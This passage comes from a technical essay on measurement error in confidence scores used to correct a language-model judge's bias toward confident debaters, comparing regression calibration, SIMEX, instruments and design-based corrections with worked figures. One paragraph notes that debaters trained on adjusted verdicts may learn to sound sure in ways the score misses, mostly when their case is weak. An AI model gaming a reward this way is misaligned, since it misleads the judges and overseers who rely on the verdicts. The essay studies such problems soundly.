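A reliability of 0.70 means that 30% of the variance in the measured gap is error, so an analyst might expect 30% of the bias to remain. But a quarter of the variance in the true gap comes from the difference between debates in which A is wrong and debates in which B is wrong. The regression already accounts for this part through q. Of the variance that is left in the measured gap, 0.43 out of 1.18 is error, which is 36%. The share can also be written as

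share of the bias left = (1 − reliability) ÷ (1 − reliability × g²)

With a reliability of 0.70, the share of the bias that remains is 30% when g is close to zero, 36% when g is 0.5 and 54% when g is 0.8. The control therefore removes the smallest share of the bias when confidence is most closely tied to the wrong answer.

*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) simulates a more extreme case, estimating the effect of blood pressure on kidney function while controlling for age. Where blood pressure depends most strongly on age, a single reading has a reliability of 0.98 by the paper's formulas, because people of different ages have very different blood pressure. But among people of the same age, the true variance is 50 and the error variance is 30, so the estimated effect shrinks to 62.5% of its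 true size. Controlling for length, formatting and debater lowers the reliability of a confidence score in the same way whenever they predict confidence, because they account for some of the true variation and none of the error.

Leaving q out of the regression would bring the share back to 30% in this example, but only because the judge sees no difference in merit. A judge that partly recognizes the right answer votes against the surer side more often, since that side is usually wrong. In a regression without q, those votes would look like a dislike of confidence, and even a perfect score would get too small a weight. So it is better to estimate the weight on debates with known answers, with q included. If the analyst applies that weight to similar debates without known answers, 36% of the bias also remains in those, on average.

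### How reliable real scores are

The scores described in earlier sections have reliabilities below 0.70 on some texts. If we take average human ratings as the true confidence, a score's reliability is the square of its correlation with those ratings. By this measure, reliability is 0.46 for Liu and Cohan's Gemini rater on the texts closest to debate arguments, and 0.32 for Pei and Jurgens's best model on randomly chosen findings. The next table applies these reliabilities to the worked example.

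| Reliability of the score | Share of the bias left | Chance that the wrong side wins at equal merit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 13% | 53% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 55% |
| 0.70 | 36% | 57% |
| 0.46 (Liu and Cohan's rater) | 61% | 62% |
| 0.32 (Pei and Jurgens's model) | 74% | 64% |

The last two rows may be too pessimistic, because human averages also contain errors. But these reliabilities are for single texts, and a verdict regression uses the gap between two scores, which can be less reliable. If both debaters hedge more on hard questions, subtracting one score from the other removes the variation they share and keeps the errors of both. Suppose single scores have a reliability of 0.80 and the two debaters' true confidence correlates at 0.4. The gap then has a reliability of about 0.71. If the correlation is 0.8, which is plausible for two copies of one model, the gap's reliability falls to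 0.44.

### Logistic regression

The formula is exact for a linear model of the log-odds, which an analyst could fit if the judge reported a probability for each verdict. It is only approximate for logistic regression on wins and losses, where Nab and Groenwold point out that the bias from random error has no exact formula. They add that the linear result is a good approximation when the effect is small to moderate or the error is small. A weight of 1.6 per standard deviation is not small, so the approximation may be less accurate here unless the error is small.

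The approximation is fairly accurate in this example. If the gaps and errors follow normal distributions, a logistic regression would estimate a weight of about 0.26 on q instead of 0.29, and about 0.91 on the score instead of 1.02. Both weights shrink because the regression does not account for some of the variation in tone, which makes the verdicts harder to predict. Without any control for tone, more of this variation is unaccounted for, and the weight on q falls from 0.80 to about 0.62. The wrong side then wins about 65% of all debates, compared with 69% of debates in which it sounds surer by exactly the average amount.

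The ratio of the two logistic weights, 0.26/0.62 or 42%, overstates the share of the bias that is left, because the two regressions shrink the weights by different amounts.

### More data makes the wrong value look certain

When a control variable is measured with noise, a larger sample makes a false conclusion more convincing. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a regression gives a statistically significant effect for a variable when the quantity the control measures fully explains that variable's association with the outcome. With the usual significance threshold, this should happen 5% of the time.

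| Sample size | Correlation of the control with the variable and the outcome | False findings, reliability 0.4 | False findings, reliability 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The error rate rises down the table, even though the correlations get weaker, because a larger sample shrinks the uncertainty around the leftover bias but not the bias itself.

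In the worked example, the true weight on q is zero, but a logistic regression would estimate about 0.26. The standard error is roughly 2.5 ÷ √n for n independent debates. The 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.8 with 100 debates, from 0.1 to 0.4 with 1,000, and from 0.21 to 0.31 with 10,000. Of these three sample sizes, only 100 debates would usually give an interval that includes the true value of zero.

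Reporting an estimate and an interval instead of a significance test does not avoid the problem. Westfall and Yarkoni give an example with a true partial correlation of 0.01, reliabilities of 0.4 and a sample of 100. The average estimate is 0.22, and 95% of the estimates fall between 0.02 and 0.40, which excludes the true value. They add that Bayesian models have the same problem if they ignore measurement error.

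They found that false findings are most common at moderate reliability and become rare when reliability is close to zero. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this pattern to an assumption that the variable of interest and the control are equally unreliable. When both are close to pure noise, a regression can't detect anything, including false effects. If only the control is noisy, the false association grows steadily as its reliability falls. This applies to a debate with a known answer, where q comes from the answer key and has no error, so a very poor confidence score leaves more bias than a mediocre one.

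### Errors that depend on the answer or the verdict

An error that is the same for every argument cancels when the analyst subtracts one score from the other, so it does no harm. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) shows this in a simulation with one predictor whose true slope is 0.50. Shifting every measured value up by one unit left the estimated slope at 0.49, the same as without error, while random error reduced it to 0.29.

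Differential error is harder to deal with, because it can push the correction in either direction. Suppose the rater shifts the gap toward or away from the wrong side by a fixed amount d, in addition to the random error. The measured gap is then w = c + d × q + u, and the same derivation gives

weight left on q = b × (g × (1 − r) − r × d)

The other values in the next table come from the worked example.

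| Shift d | What could cause it | Weight left on q | Chance that the wrong side wins at equal merit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | The rater knows the answer and scores the false argument as less sure | 0.49 | 62% |
| 0 | Random error only | 0.29 | 57% |
| +0.2 | The rater scores honest arguments slightly too low | 0.09 | 52% |
| +0.5 | The rater treats a firm statement that the evidence is missing as very unsure | −0.22 | 45% |

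A negative shift leaves more of the bias than random error alone. A large positive shift overcorrects, so the judge appears to favor the right side on its merits. A shift of about 0.29 would exactly cancel the leftover bias, so a weight of zero on q doesn't prove that the score is accurate.

Errors can also depend on the verdict. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, simulated a text classifier with 74% accuracy whose labels tended to be slightly too low when the outcome was higher than the other variables predicted. This correlation was only −0.17, but the estimated effect of the classified variable had the wrong sign.

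In a debate, a rater that scored winning arguments slightly too low could do the same. The regression might then suggest that the judge penalizes confidence, and the adjustment would give extra votes to the more confident side. A rater that shares the judge's tendencies would inflate the confidence weight instead.

High average accuracy doesn't protect against this. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated three annotators labeling an outcome in 10,000 medical records, where the true effect of a drug is 1.0.

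| Annotator | Accuracy | Errors | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85.0% | Random | 0.62 |
| 2 | 93.6% | Misses more cases among treated patients | 0.37 |
| 3 | 93.8% | Misses more cases among untreated patients | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator produced the smallest bias. The numbers from this simulation don't carry over to a verdict regression, because the errors here are in the outcome and there they are in a covariate, but the pattern of errors matters in both.

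Yang and Wang also had eight language models rescore pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy program. Human graders had found an effect of 0.44, while the models' estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human graders' (0.73) gave only a modest estimate, and the model that came closest to 0.44 had a correlation of 0.65. An analyst who chooses a confidence rater by its correlation with human ratings, as Liu and Cohan did, could therefore pick one that adjusts verdicts less accurately than another.

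Random error in the confidence score can become differential when adjusted verdicts are used as a training reward. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that a classifier's errors may become systematic when it affects the behavior it measures, as when forum moderators rely on a toxicity score. Debaters trained on adjusted verdicts learn to sound sure in ways the score misses, and they gain most from this when their case is weak. The score would then increasingly underestimate the confidence of wrong arguments, so d would become more negative as training continued.

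### Weight that moves between covariates

The derivation holds when q is any variable that correlates with confidence, such as length, and not only when q is the side that is wrong. Suppose the true confidence gap grows by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of extra length, and length itself has no effect on the verdict. With the same values as before, length gets a weight of 0.29. Each standard deviation of extra length then seems to raise the odds of winning by 34%, more than the 27% that Zilinskas and colleagues found for bold text tested alone.

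An analyst who keeps the length effect, on the grounds that longer arguments contain more evidence, also keeps the part of the confidence bias that was misattributed to length. Setting both the confidence and length differences to zero removes that part along with the length effect.

*The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* describes how error in measuring a confounder biases the estimated effect of an exposure, even when the exposure has no error. If both affect the outcome in the same direction, the error exaggerates the exposure's effect when the two are positively correlated and pushes the estimate the other way when they are negatively correlated. Careful debaters who add qualifications may write arguments that are both longer and less confident, so a judge that favors both length and confidence could appear to have no bias toward length.

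TeBlunthuis and colleagues found a case of this in real data. They used Google's Perspective classifier to label toxic comments among 448,000 from news sites, with 92% accuracy. They then ran a regression to see whether the number of likes on a comment was related to whether it mentioned race or ethnicity, controlling for toxicity. With the classifier's labels, the regression wrongly suggested that toxicity explained the relationship. The classifier's errors distorted the result for likes even though likes were counted exactly and their correlation with the errors was only 0.007.

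Measurement error can also shift weight from support onto confidence, so that the analyst reports a confidence bias in a judge that has none. Suppose a judge ignores how confident an argument sounds and gives a weight of 1.6 to how well it is supported, and support has a correlation of 0.5 with confidence. If the analyst's measure of support has a reliability of 0.70 and the confidence score is exact, the estimated weight on confidence is 0.29. If the confidence score also has a reliability of 0.70, the estimated weight is still 0.19.

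This should make analysts cautious about small confidence weights. In Sharma and colleagues' regression on human preferences, no feature had a weight above about 0.24, and GPT-4's errors in labeling the other features could alone produce an effect of that size. The edited-answer experiments do not have this problem.

*Interactions between latent variables in count regression models* notes that when several covariates are noisy, the bias can go in any direction. Its direction is hard to predict without knowing how large each error is and how the covariates correlate. This applies to a regression with separate terms for hedges, boosters and the rated strength of each argument.

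### Which confidence the score should measure

The formula treats c as if there were one true confidence gap, but there are at least three candidates, and a score can be accurate for one and poor for another.

| What c could mean | How to check a score against it | What a score that passes could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The markers in the text | Recount the words | Flat assertions, which contain no markers |
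| How sure the text sounds to people | Average ratings from several readers | A word that barely affects people but changes the judge's verdict |
| Whatever in the wording moves this judge | Verdicts on edited copies | How the text sounds to anyone else |

Adding "undoubtedly" to a flat assertion changes its word-list score a lot but barely changes a reader's impression, and the judge's reaction may differ from both. EMBER's judges penalized boosters such as "I am certain", which people would probably hear as more confident. Even a score that matched human impressions perfectly would therefore adjust these verdicts in the wrong direction.

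The derivation requires c to be whatever the judge reacts to, because b is the judge's weight on it. Any difference between that and what the score measures counts as error, even if the score agrees with every human reader. Suppose a score has a reliability of 0.90 as a measure of human impressions, and those impressions correlate at 0.8 with what the judge reacts to. The score's reliability as a measure of what the judge reacts to is then only 0.9 × 0.8², or 0.58. If the mismatch is unrelated to which side is wrong, about 50% of the bias remains in the worked example, compared with the 13% the analyst would expect from a reliability of 0.90.

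Better human ratings wouldn't close the gap between how confident a text sounds to people and how the judge reacts to it. People disagree about how sure a text sounds, as Ghafouri and colleagues' coder agreement of about 0.7 suggests, and averaging more ratings reduces the effect of that disagreement on the score. Westfall and Yarkoni's figures imply that six ratings with a reliability of 0.4 each have a combined reliability of 0.8. But averaging can only bring the score closer to the human impression.

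If confidence is defined as everything that wins the judge's votes, it includes bold type and good evidence, and the adjustment would remove their effect on the verdict. The definition has to be limited to wording that changes how certain a text sounds, and only human readers can settle which wording does that. Human ratings are therefore useful for deciding which wording to include in the measure, and the judge's verdicts on edited copies are useful for deciding how much weight each kind of wording should get.

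A confidence rater's agreement with people on one kind of text is also weak evidence that it will agree with them on another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about language models that stand in for people in surveys and experiments. In one comparison it reviews, covering 156 published studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A confidence rater that matches people on news comments could similarly find differences between debate speeches that readers don't perceive.

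A score's reliability also depends on the judge. If one judge reacts mostly to hedges and another to emphatic claims, the same scores for the same arguments could have a reliability of 0.70 for the first judge and 0.40 for the second. In the worked example, 36% of the bias would then remain for the first judge and 67% for the second.

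## Methods that correct for an imperfect confidence score

An analyst with a noisy confidence score can either reduce the noise or estimate it and correct the weights in the verdict regression. In the worked example, the score has a reliability of 0.70. Without correction, its weight is 1.02 instead of 1.6, and the weight on q, which marks the wrong side, is 0.29 (36% of the original bias) instead of zero.

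### Averaging independent ratings

Averaging two ratings with independent errors halves the error variance, from 0.43 to 0.21. This raises the share of the remaining variation that is real from 0.64 to 0.78 and leaves 22% of the bias.

If the raters share errors, averaging stops helping early. When a share s of each rater's error variance is common to all of them, the average of k ratings has an error variance of

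0.43 × (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

| Ratings averaged | Bias left, independent errors | Bias left, half the error variance shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 22% | 30% |
| 4 | 13% | 26% |
| 8 | 7% | 24% |
| Very many | 0% | 22% |

Shared errors also make the scores look more reliable than they are. Each rater here has a reliability of 0.70, so two raters with independent errors would correlate at 0.70. If they share half their error variance, they correlate at 0.85. An analyst who mistakes that for the reliability of one rater would expect 19% of the bias to remain instead of 36%.

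The ratings should therefore be collected in as many different ways as possible. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, recommend sampling across prompts and models as well as repeating the same request. In their demonstrations on business texts, small choices such as the phrasing of the prompt moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They also warn that a researcher can keep trying prompts until one gives the desired result, so it is best to fix the set of prompts before looking at any verdicts.

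### Regression calibration

Regression calibration leaves the confidence score unchanged and corrects the weight given to it. It requires gold labels for a sample of debates and takes three steps.

1. In the gold sample, regress the human-rated confidence gap on the measured gap, q and the other covariates.
2. Use that regression to predict the true gap in every debate.
3. Fit the verdict regression with the predicted gap in place of the measured one.

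In the example, the first step gives a predicted gap of 0.64 × w + 0.18 × q, where w is the measured gap. Replacing the measured gap with the predicted one raises its weight from 1.02 to 1.02 ÷ 0.64 = 1.6 and lowers the weight on q from 0.29 to 0.29 − 1.6 × 0.18, which is about zero.

With 100 gold-labelled debates, the 95% interval for the 0.64 estimate runs from about 0.54 to 0.73, so the corrected weight could be between 1.4 and 1.9. With 400 debates, the weight's range is 1.5 to 1.7.

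Random disagreement among the human raters does not bias this method, because their ratings are the outcome in the first step. Noise in an outcome widens the interval without biasing the slope. The slope is therefore a better guide than the squared correlation between the score and the ratings, which the noise lowers.

The method assumes that the score's errors are unrelated to the verdict once the model includes the true gap and the other covariates. The errors can depend on which side is right, as long as the first step includes q, but the method fails if they depend on the verdict. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tested a version by Fong and Tyler, which combines calibration with an estimate from the gold labels alone. It recovered the true effect when a classifier with 72% accuracy made random errors. When the errors depended on the outcome and there were few gold labels, it was nearly as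 bad as no correction.

Calibration also does not reduce the noise in a single debate's confidence score. Suppose the test flight's argument in the aircraft debate really sounds one standard deviation more confident than the opposing argument. Raising the correction from 1.02 to 1.6 per standard deviation raises the chance of overturning the wrong verdict from 29% to 58%, but it also gives the score's errors more weight. In a debate where both arguments sound equally confident and the judge rightly gives one side 80%, the error alone would overturn the verdict 9% of the time, up from 2%. Only a more accurate score improves both rates, so averaging is worth doing even when gold labels are available.

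### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) requires an estimate of the error variance but no gold labels. The analyst adds increasing amounts of random noise to the scores, refits the regression each time, and records how the weights change. The analyst then fits a curve to these results and extends it back to zero error to estimate the weights that error-free scores would have given.

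| Error variance in the score | Weight on the score | Weight on q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three times the original | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Twice the original | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| The original, 0.43 | 1.02 | 0.29 |
| Zero, extrapolated with a quadratic curve | 1.40 | 0.10 |
| Zero, true values | 1.60 | 0 |

The quadratic curve leaves about 12% of the bias uncorrected because the true relationship bends more sharply near zero. The analyst repeats each simulation many times and averages the results to keep the added noise from affecting the answer.

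The SIMEX correction will be wrong if the error variance is wrong. An analyst could estimate that variance from the disagreement between two raters, but disagreement reflects only the errors they do not share. If they share half of the error variance, the estimate is 0.21 instead of 0.43, and even a perfect extrapolation would leave 22% of the bias. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call SIMEX powerful and general but think it unnecessary when gold labels exist, and they did not test it.

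### A second measure as an instrument

A word list and a language-model rater make different mistakes, so the analyst can use the word list as an instrument to correct the rater's score. The analyst regresses the rater's gap on the word-list gap and q, then puts the predicted gap into the verdict regression. The prediction contains only the part of the rater's score that the word list also picks up. If the two measures' errors are independent, that part is real confidence, and the estimated weight on confidence is 1.6.

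Even a poor instrument, such as a word list with a reliability of 0.30, gives the right weight on average, but the analyst would need about four times as many debates to estimate that weight as precisely as with a perfect score.

However, the method is sensitive to errors that the two measures share. A word list and a careless rater might both count a quoted "probably" against the debater who quotes it. If the errors of the two measures in this example correlate at just 0.15, the estimated weight is 1.33 and 17% of the bias remains. The method also fails if the instrument affects verdicts other than through expressed confidence. A word such as "undoubtedly" may influence the judge beyond making the argument sound surer, and the regression would attribute that extra influence to confidence.

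### Maximum-likelihood adjustment

When the errors may depend on the verdict, the analyst has to model them or measure them directly with gold labels. TeBlunthuis and colleagues do the former with a method they call maximum-likelihood adjustment, which fits three models together:

- the verdict regression, with true confidence as a covariate
- an error model, which predicts the score from true confidence, the verdict and the other covariates
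- an exposure model, which predicts true confidence from the other covariates

The method uses a debate's gold label when one exists. Otherwise, it includes a copy of the debate for each possible value of true confidence and weights each copy by how likely that value is.

Suppose the rater judges only whether A sounds surer than B, which is true in half of all debates. The rater says yes in 85% of the debates where A does sound surer and in 25% of the others. A wins 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. For an unlabelled debate where the rater says yes and A wins, the copy where A sounds surer has a weight of 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.34, and the other copy has a weight of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05. The first copy therefore gets 87% of the total weight. If the rater's errors depend on the verdict, the error model uses separate error rates for debates that A won and debates that A lost.

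In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 observations and 100 to 400 gold labels, this method recovered the true effect whether the errors were random or depended on the outcome. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing gold labels several times with random draws from a predictive model, also recovered the true effect when the mismeasured variable was a covariate, but its estimates were less precise.

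The correction can leave bias if the error model is incomplete. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues left out a variable that affected the errors, the weight on the misclassified variable stayed close to the truth, but the weight on the other covariate was still clearly biased. In a debate, that other covariate could be q, which the analyst reads as the judge's skill. Their software handles categories but not graded scores, so an analyst would have to sort confidence gaps into bands or write a continuous version.

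### Correcting with a random sample of gold labels

Design-based supervised learning does not model the errors. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, start from a sample of texts for human labelling in which every text has a known chance of selection. They train a model on those labels to predict what people would say about every text, using the machine's label as an input. Each text is predicted by a model that did not see its own label. Each text then gets a corrected label:

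corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

The second term applies only to texts in the sample. If the prediction is 0.60, the human label is 0.50 and the chance of selection is 10%, the corrected label is 0.60 + (0.50 − 0.60)/0.10 = −0.40. This value makes no sense for a single text, but the labelled text represents ten, and averages of corrected labels are unbiased however inaccurate the predictions are.

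In one test, a language model labelled 500 texts for misinformation, with 77.6% accuracy, to estimate the share of each class. Estimates from the machine labels alone were off by 9.0 percentage points, and their 95% intervals contained the true share 0.6% of the time. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true share 96.2% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

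The 2023 method applies when the outcome is machine-labelled. Egami and colleagues say it does not cover text used as a predictor, and a confidence score in a verdict regression is a predictor. The method does apply directly to the question of whether debaters who are wrong sound more confident, because confidence is the outcome there.

Using corrected labels as a covariate in the verdict regression would add a great deal of noise, but the same idea works if the analyst instead corrects the averages that go into the regression. Among debates with the same q, the score's covariance with the judge's log-odds is 1.2 and its variance is 1.18, so the uncorrected weight is 1.2 ÷ 1.18, or 1.02. The variance of true confidence, estimated from the gold labels, is only 0.75, so the corrected weight is 1.2 ÷ 0.75, or 1.6. If the errors depend on the verdict, the covariance is wrong too, and the analyst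 can correct it with the gold sample in the same way.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the machine's labels directly, without training a second model. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) sets out the steps for estimating an average. The analyst averages the machine's labels over all texts, then subtracts the average difference between machine and human labels in the gold sample.

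In a hypothetical set of 10,000 debates, 400 have gold labels, and the rater knows the answers and scores the false side 0.2 too low. The rater's scores favour the wrong side by an average of 0.30. In the gold sample, the rater's gap is 0.20 smaller than the gold gap, so the corrected gap is 0.50. The 95% interval is ±0.068, compared with ±0.085 for the gold labels alone. The scores for the other 9,600 debates therefore narrow the interval about as much as 230 extra gold labels would, which is a modest gain for a rater this noisy.

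*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four datasets with four machine annotators. Both methods became unstable below 200 human labels. Above that, design-based supervised learning usually had the smaller error, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than the human labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why. Prediction-powered inference was less precise but more consistent. The benchmark covered only labelled outcomes and left out predict-then-debias, a newer approach. Kluger and colleagues published a version of predict-then-debias for imputed covariates in 2025, and that version is closer to what a confidence score requires.

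### Why the gold sample has to be random

Both methods depend on the gold sample representing the whole dataset. An analyst who labeled only the arguments on which the word list and the rater disagree would overestimate the error, because errors are most likely there. If the calibration slope were estimated at 0.45 instead of 0.64, the corrected weight on confidence would be 2.3, and the adjustment would take votes away from debaters who had earned them.

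The analyst can still label a larger share of the disputed debates, as long as every debate has some chance of selection and the analyst records that chance. If disputed debates have a 30% chance and the rest have 5%, each labelled disputed debate counts as about 3.3 debates and each of the other labelled debates counts as 20.

Gold labels also go out of date. Egami and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover texts written after the labelling, so researchers need to label a new sample of arguments at each stage of the debaters' training.

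### Keeping the rater's probabilities

A rater that sorts arguments into "hesitant", "neutral" and "emphatic" can also report a probability for each label. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested whether keeping all such probabilities works better than keeping only the top label. They used three language models and three datasets, which covered opinion in news, hate speech and protest events.

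| Correction with human labels | Comparisons in which probabilities gave a smaller error | Reduction in error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 of 9 | Mixed |
| Prediction-powered | 9 of 9 | 3.4% to 20.8% |
| Design-based | 9 of 9 | 0.6% to 4.1% |

The design-based gains are small because that method already learns from the human labels how to use the model's top label. On the news and protest data, they were still equivalent to needing 6% to 12% fewer human labels. The probabilities cost nothing extra to collect, so there is little reason to discard them. The labelled variable was again the outcome, so the gain for a covariate is unknown.

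In their results on the hate speech and protest data, the uncorrected regression on probabilities had a smaller total error than the design-based one in five of six comparisons. With 300 to 450 human labels, the correction added more random error than the bias it removed. An analyst who wants the single closest estimate from a small gold sample might reasonably skip the correction. But the random error shrinks as the analyst adds labels, and only the corrected estimate comes with a reliable confidence interval.

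### When the codebook is incomplete

A codebook is the set of written instructions that tells raters what to count. Halterman and Keith simulated 10,000 events, 1,000 of them with human labels, to see what happens when a codebook omits something important. Peaceful protests raised the outcome by 1, and violent events lowered it by 5. The codebook did not say whether violent events counted as protests, so both human and machine raters included them. Given the simulation's settings, the estimated effect of a protest should be about −0.5 instead of +1. Neither design-based correction nor a more accurate machine helped, because the human labels contained the same mistake.

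A debate codebook might have no rule for rating a firm statement that the evidence is missing. If both the rater and the people score such statements as very unsure, the gap shifts towards the wrong side, and with the earlier shift of 0.5 the uncorrected weight on q is −0.22. Correcting for random error makes this worse because the gold labels now contain the same shift as the scores. The corrected weight on q is −0.80, and the judge seems to pick the right side on merit 69% of the time, when the true rate is 50%.

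Halterman and Keith suggest two tests of a codebook. Subject experts should agree that it covers everything that could affect the result, and two experts working separately with only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. The second standard is too strict for confidence ratings, because people differ about how sure a text sounds even when they follow the same rules, but it is reasonable for the rules themselves, such as those on whose doubt a quoted "probably" expresses or how to score a denial.

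It is most important that the human raters have the complete codebook, because in Halterman and Keith's scheme a complete prompt for the machine cannot correct gold labels that follow an incomplete codebook. An incomplete prompt is harmless if the gold labels are right.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it needs | Error that depends on the right answer | Error that depends on the verdict |
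| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging | Several ratings per argument | Remains | Remains |
| Regression calibration | Gold sample | Corrected if q is in the calibration | Remains |
| SIMEX | Error variance | Remains | Remains |
| Instrument | Second measure with separate errors | Remains in the weight on q | Remains |
| Maximum-likelihood adjustment | Gold sample and a model of the errors | Corrected if the error model includes q | Corrected if the error model includes the verdict |
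| Design-based and prediction-powered methods | Random gold sample with known chances of selection | Corrected | Corrected |

The methods in the last two rows assume the human labels are exact, whereas plain regression calibration tolerates random human error. If the average human rating of a gap has a reliability of 0.80, treating it as exact leaves about 25% of the bias in the worked example.

### A procedure for a debate dataset

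The following steps suit a few thousand debates on questions with known answers.

1. Write the codebook. Have two people rate about 50 arguments with it, discuss every large disagreement, and add a rule for each one that comes from the instructions and not from taste.
2. Score every argument with at least two language models from developers other than the judge's, using several prompts, and with a word list. Keep the probabilities. Average the model ratings.
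3. Draw about 400 debates at random, and never fewer than 200. Have people rate both arguments in each, one at a time, without seeing the verdict, the opponent or the right answer.
4. Collect at least two ratings per argument, which makes 1,600 ratings, or about 13 hours of work at 30 seconds each. Two are enough for regression calibration. Collect six if a later step calls for a method that treats the human average as exact.
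5. Put scores and human ratings on the same scale, subtract one from the other in each debate, and regress the difference on the verdict and q. With 400 debates and precise human ratings, this estimates a shift to within about ±0.06 standard deviations.
6. If the difference does not depend on the verdict, use regression calibration. If it does, use maximum-likelihood adjustment or a design-based correction.
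7. Resample whole questions to compute the intervals, and repeat the calibration in each resample so that its uncertainty counts.
8. Report the uncorrected estimate, the estimate from the gold debates alone and the corrected one. Compare the corrected weight with the effect of deleting markers from a sample of debates.

For the fifth step, TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest testing instead whether the verdict helps predict the score once the human label is in the model. This works when human labels are exact. When they are noisy, the verdict carries information about true confidence that the labels miss, so the test can give a false positive. Subtracting the human rating from the score avoids this.

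Few researchers use these correction methods. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers. Of these, 85% reported the classifier's accuracy, but only one corrected its results for the errors.

Analysts with no gold labels can still repeat the correction for every plausible reliability and report the range of results. The results below are for the worked example, assuming the analyst knows only the uncorrected weights of 1.02 and 0.29.

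| Assumed reliability | Weight on confidence | Weight on q | Chance that the wrong side wins when both sound equally sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 0.90 | 1.16 | 0.22 | 55% |
| 0.80 | 1.34 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 0.70 | 1.60 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 1.98 | −0.19 | 45% |
| 0.50 | 2.59 | −0.49 | 38% |

The judge rewards confidence in every row, so that finding holds despite random error in the scores. Random error could overturn the claim that the judge leans towards wrong answers on the merits, because that claim reverses below a reliability of 0.70, and published raters have scored lower than that on text resembling debates. A shift in the scores towards one side would change these results further. At a reliability of 0.70, each 0.1 of undetected shift changes the weight on q by 0.16.
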